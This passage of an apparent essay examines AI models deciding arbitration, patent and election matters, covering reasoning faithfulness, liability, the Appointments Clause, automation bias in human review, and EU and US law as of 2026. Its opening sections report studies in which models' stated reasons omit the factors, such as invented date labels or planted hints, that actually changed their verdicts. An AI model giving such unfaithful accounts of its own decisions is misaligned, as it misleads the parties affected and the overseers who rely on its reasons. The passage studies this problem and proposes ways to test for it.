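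Researchers test whether a model's stated reasons are faithful by changing something that shouldn't affect its decision and, if the decision changes, checking whether the reasons mention it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose the better of two texts, each with an invented label such as "new (2025)" or "old (1950)". With creative writing, swapping the labels changed how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first text by 71 percentage points, yet its reasons never mentioned the dates. On factual questions, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the dates 46% of the time, but its choices still shifted by 37 points. A date can be a fair reason to distrust a factual answer, but it is hardly a reason to reject a story. The researchers used older models and asked them only for a short justification.

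Models that reason at length are somewhat better at disclosing what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, its use appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. But a hint makes the reasoning unnecessary, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. A model that has to compare forty emails with a contract may need its reasoning more than a model that has been given the answer.

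The closest legal test is *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026). They asked seven open models whether the facts of a case violated one article of the European Convention on Human Rights, such as the right to private life. Then they kept the facts the same and asked about another article, such as the ban on torture. They did much the same with US Supreme Court cases and confidentiality agreements. The models named the correct legal authority in at least two-thirds of their answers, but changing the authority changed the verdict only 30% to 77% of the time in the court cases and 43% to 50% with the agreements.

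These figures probably overstate the problem, because the same facts can violate both articles or neither. In another test, Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and left the surrounding text unchanged. The verdict changed at most 22% of the time, but a careful lawyer might also have kept the same verdict. Each comparison used only about thirty cases per model, and none of the models was among the strongest of 2026. Still, the results show that a correct citation is weak evidence that the model based its verdict on the cited law.

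Human judges rationalise too. The federal judges who seemed to favour an injured woman in Posner and Saran's car accident case never mentioned sympathy. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), people chose which of two faces they found more attractive, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. They noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, and many explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

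An institution can test a model's reasons the way Volokh would test for prejudice, by changing one detail and rerunning the case. If the stated reason for the owner's loss is that she never used the word "defect", the institution can add the word to a copy of her email and run the case twenty more times. If she still loses every time, the missing word alone didn't decide the case. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for factors that change a model's hiring, loan and admission decisions but seldom appear in its reasons. An arbitration institution could run a similar search on its old files.

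A judge's reasons are also useful because they commit her. If she writes that a vague email can report a defect, lawyers will hold her to it in the next case. A model's reasons don't bind anyone unless the institution adds them to the material the model has to follow.

### Questioning the decider

Courts rarely let a losing party question an official about how he or she reached a decision. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said that the Secretary of Agriculture should not have been questioned in this way about his decision on livestock fees. The usual reasons for this rule, such as protecting officials' time and independence, don't apply to a model, so a losing party could have the model rerun her case with different facts.

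A person can check how a model reached its decision only if the provider and the institution using it let her. Houston's school district once scored its teachers with a private company's secret formulas and could dismiss those who scored badly. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2025 case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had rated the credit of someone who was then refused a phone contract. It held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator must see the information and decide how much to disclose.

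The duty to accept a challenge falls mainly on the institution, because it chooses the provider and can insist on a contract that allows testing.

### Immunity and disclaimers

The law protects human judges from most personal consequences of their decisions. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that a woman couldn't sue the Indiana judge who had approved her mother's request to sterilize her at 15, because he had performed a judicial act and hadn't clearly lacked jurisdiction. The judge had held no hearing, the girl had no lawyer, and doctors told her that they were removing her appendix. Judges have this immunity because they might decide timidly if they feared a lawsuit from every losing party. Judges' rulings can still be appealed, and judges can be disciplined or removed from office.

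American courts give similar immunity to arbitrators and the institutions that administer their cases. England's Arbitration Act 1996 protects both unless they act in bad faith. A careless arbitrator still risks her reputation, and parties might not choose her again.

It is unclear whether a model's provider would share this immunity. In *Antoine v. Byers & Anderson* (1993), the Supreme Court denied immunity to a court reporter who had failed to produce a transcript, because reporters don't exercise the kind of judgment that judges do. A provider could argue that its model does exercise such judgment. But most providers describe their models as tools and protect themselves by contract instead.

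Providers' standard business terms usually offer a model's output "as is", exclude lost profits and limit total liability to about what the buyer paid over the previous year. Suppose an institution pays $50,000 a year for a model that wrongly rules against 500 customers, who lose $4,800 each. Their losses total $2.4 million, but the provider owes the institution at most about $50,000, or $100 per customer, and has no contract with the customers themselves. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 also forbid automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including legal matters and essential government services. An institution that moved to level 4 with an OpenAI model could therefore breach its own contract.

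The EU's new product liability rules cover software and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation under them for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but a wrong arbitration award usually causes only financial loss, which the rules don't cover on its own.

That leaves the institution to answer for the decision. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about a refund, a tribunal in British Columbia made the airline pay and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. An arbitral institution has an immunity that Air Canada lacked, but it could waive that immunity and set up a fund to compensate parties who lose money through wrong awards. If 1% of 10,000 awards a year proved wrong, at an average loss of $4,800, the fund would cost $480,000 a year, or $48 per case. Because the fund would cover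 the loss, the winner could keep the money and the award would stay final.

Money can't replace every kind of penalty. One of the Cochise County supervisors who refused to certify Arizona's 2022 election pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour in 2024 and received probation, which may deter other officials from refusing. A penalty for a model's decisions would have to fall on the people who run it.

### United States v. Arthrex

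A federal patent decision uses government power, and the Constitution's Appointments Clause limits who may exercise that power. The President appoints principal officers, such as department heads, with the Senate's consent. Congress can let the President alone, a court or a department head appoint inferior officers, whose work a principal officer must supervise. The clause doesn't cover ordinary employees. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause*, an officer holds a continuing position established by law and exercises "significant authority".

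Arthrex, the company in *United States v. Arthrex, Inc.* (2021), owned a patent on a knotless device for reattaching soft tissue to bone. When a competitor challenged the patent, three judges of the Patent Trial and Appeal Board found it invalid. The Secretary of Commerce had appointed the judges, but no superior officer in the executive branch could review their decision. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that inferior officers can't have this unreviewable power, writing that a "diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability".

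Thomas (2021), writing for the four dissenters in *United States v. Arthrex, Inc*, argued that the Patent Office's Director already had plenty of control over the judges because the Director could choose who heard each case. Thomas also cited a 1793 law that let three arbitrators make the final decision when two people claimed the same invention.

The Court solved the problem by letting the Director review the Board's decisions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Preserves Patent Trial and Appeal Board* (2021) explains. The Director doesn't have to review all of them, according to the passage that Jones Day's *Supreme Court Arthrex Decided* (2021) reproduces. Arthrex, which had won in the Supreme Court, then asked for this review while the directorship was vacant. The commissioner for patents, whom the Senate hadn't confirmed, refused it. The Federal Circuit upheld his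 refusal in 2022, so Arthrex never got a decision from a Senate-confirmed officer.

For a model that grants patents, *Arthrex* matters most at level 5. If nobody in the executive branch could overturn the model's ruling, the ruling would have the same defect as the Board's decisions. A right to go to court wouldn't fix that, because Arthrex already had that right. At level 4, the office could argue that the Director remains in charge because she can change any result. But the office issues about 300,000 patents a year. If she spent five minutes on each, she would need 25,000 hours, or more than twelve working years, to review one year's patents.

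*Arthrex* concerned a trial-like review of an existing patent, and courts might treat a first examination differently. The Ninth Circuit held in 2025 that the officials who issue final orders in some deportation cases are employees rather than officers, according to Devin's Digest's *Deciding Service officers in administrative removal proceedings are not inferior officers* (2025). If patent examiners are also employees, a model doing their work would raise fewer constitutional problems.

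A model probably couldn't hold a federal office itself. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2025) refers to an "individual" in its test for who counts as an officer. The Federal Circuit relied on the same word in the Patent Act when it held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a human can be an inventor. The patent office could therefore call the model a tool and treat its rulings as the Director's. A disappointed applicant could reply that nobody lawfully appointed had decided the case. Courts haven't settled whether the Appointments Clause applies to someone who exercises significant authority without holding an established office. In 2007 the Office of Legal Counsel argued that Congress couldn't avoid the clause by hiring a contractor to run the Justice Department, and a rented model raises a similar problem.

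The clause doesn't apply to private arbitrators, who get their power from a contract, or to county election officials, who get theirs from state law.

### What a human signature adds

The usual solution is to have a human sign. A signatory can hold an office, answer questions and lose her job. But in *Humans in the Loop*, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) identify nine roles that such a person might play. She might correct errors, keep the system running when it fails, justify its decisions, protect people's dignity, take the blame or deliberately slow things down. She might also reassure the public that humans are in control, help people deal with the system, or keep a human in a job. A reviewer needs time and expertise to correct errors, but she only has to be named to take the blame. If lawmakers don't choose a role, they may get a reviewer who can only take the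 blame and expect her to correct errors.

Experiments on automation bias show that people often fail to catch a machine's mistakes. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students watch instruments in a simple flight simulation. Students without a computer aid missed 3% of the events that mattered, while those with an aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the AI's rating was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

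Evidence from courts is more reassuring. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and risk-assessment tools, found that the tools had at most a very modest effect and that judges didn't seem to rely on them too much. Judges in Kentucky followed one tool's recommendations at first and later drifted back to their old habits, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). But rejecting a draft award takes more work than ignoring a risk score, so drafts may well produce more automation bias.

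An invented example shows how much a signature can add. Suppose a model makes the wrong decision in 8% of its drafts. The reviewer catches 40% of these errors, but she also spoils 1% of the correct drafts by changing the result. In 1,000 cases, the model makes 80 errors, of which 48 get past her, and she adds about 9 of her own. About 57 decisions, or 5.7%, are therefore wrong. If e is the model's error rate, c the share of errors she catches and s the share of correct drafts she spoils, the share of wrong decisions is

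e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

Now suppose the institution cuts her time, and she catches fewer errors but still spoils 1% of correct drafts:

| Review | Errors caught | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 40% | 5.7% |
| Fifteen minutes | 20% | 7.3% |
| Three minutes | 5% | 8.5% |
| None | 0% | 8.0% |

The three-minute review is worse than no review, because with these figures the reviewer has to catch at least 11.5% of the errors to do more good than harm. Review becomes harder to justify as the model improves, and if the model's error rate falls below about 2.4%, even the one-hour review adds more mistakes than it removes. Reviewers could avoid this by changing a draft only when they can point to a specific mistake in it.

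Real reviews can be much shorter than three minutes. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its process.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and found that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. He also found that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the person at the end of the process. Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that its plan for human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan.

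An institution could gather this evidence by planting errors in some drafts before they reach the arbitrator. Airport security does something similar by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans. If arbitrators caught only one planted error in twenty, their signatures would be weak evidence that the other awards were correct. The institution would have to correct the planted errors before issuing any award, and it should tell arbitrators that it runs such tests.

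Signatures still have a use despite Green's criticism, because an arbitrator who signs can be the lawful decider and the person a party complains to. But if she has no time to disagree with the draft, it is unfair to make her take the blame for the model and the institution.

### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act lists "high-risk" uses of AI, including helping a judicial authority research facts and law or apply the law to a case. The list also includes similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, which presumably covers arbitration, and systems meant to influence an election or how people vote. A model that certified a count might fall outside the election category, since its purpose would be to record the outcome. Patent examination isn't on the list.

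The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for these systems to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private arbitration company therefore has a reason to launch its model before the 2027 deadline. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the European Commission has also issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

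The Act allows high-risk systems, but their human overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, resist automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The Act's preamble adds that the final decision in court must remain a human activity. The preamble isn't binding, but together with the oversight rules it makes levels 4 and 5 hard to defend.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which limits fully automated decisions, already applies. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice treated the article as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody objects. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a poor score for a woman, and the bank refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, but the court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the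 same reasoning, a model's draft could be the real decision at level 3 if arbitrators nearly always sign it.

Besides explicit consent, the exceptions in Article 22 cover decisions necessary for a contract and decisions authorized by statute. Under the consent and contract exceptions, the person still has a right to human intervention, so those exceptions can justify level 4 but not level 5. The article protects only individuals, so if the joiner traded through a company, the café owner could insist on human intervention but the joiner's company couldn't.

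The United States has no general federal statute on automated decisions. A White House memorandum of April 2025 tells federal agencies that when AI output is a principal basis for a decision with legal effects, they must test the AI, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. This would cover a model that decided patent applications, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements. Starting in January 2027, California will ban arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI. State election laws assign the duty to certify to particular officials. A model could prepare the papers for them at levels 1 to 3, but levels 4 and 5 would need new legislation.

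| Level | AI Act, for disputes | GDPR Article 22 | US patent law | California arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clerical help | Not high-risk | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2. Search and summary | Usually high-risk, but allowed | Usually allowed | Allowed | Allowed, with disclosure of AI material from outside the record |
| 3. Draft and signature | Allowed with effective oversight | Needs an exception if the signer relies heavily on the draft | Allowed if a human examiner decides | Possibly forbidden |
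| 4. Human on request | Hard to defend | Needs an exception | Doubtful, even if the Director can review | Forbidden to a human arbitrator; unclear if the contract names only a model |
| 5. No human review | Harder still to defend | Needs a statute | Probably unconstitutional | As at level 4 |

At level 3, much depends on what the signer does. Under California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, human involvement means that a person knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules cover matters such as loans, housing and jobs, not the three settings here, but an arbitration institution could adopt the same standard and record how long each arbitrator spends on a draft, which documents she opens and what she changes. The institution could then check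 those records if the café owner later claimed that nobody had read her email.
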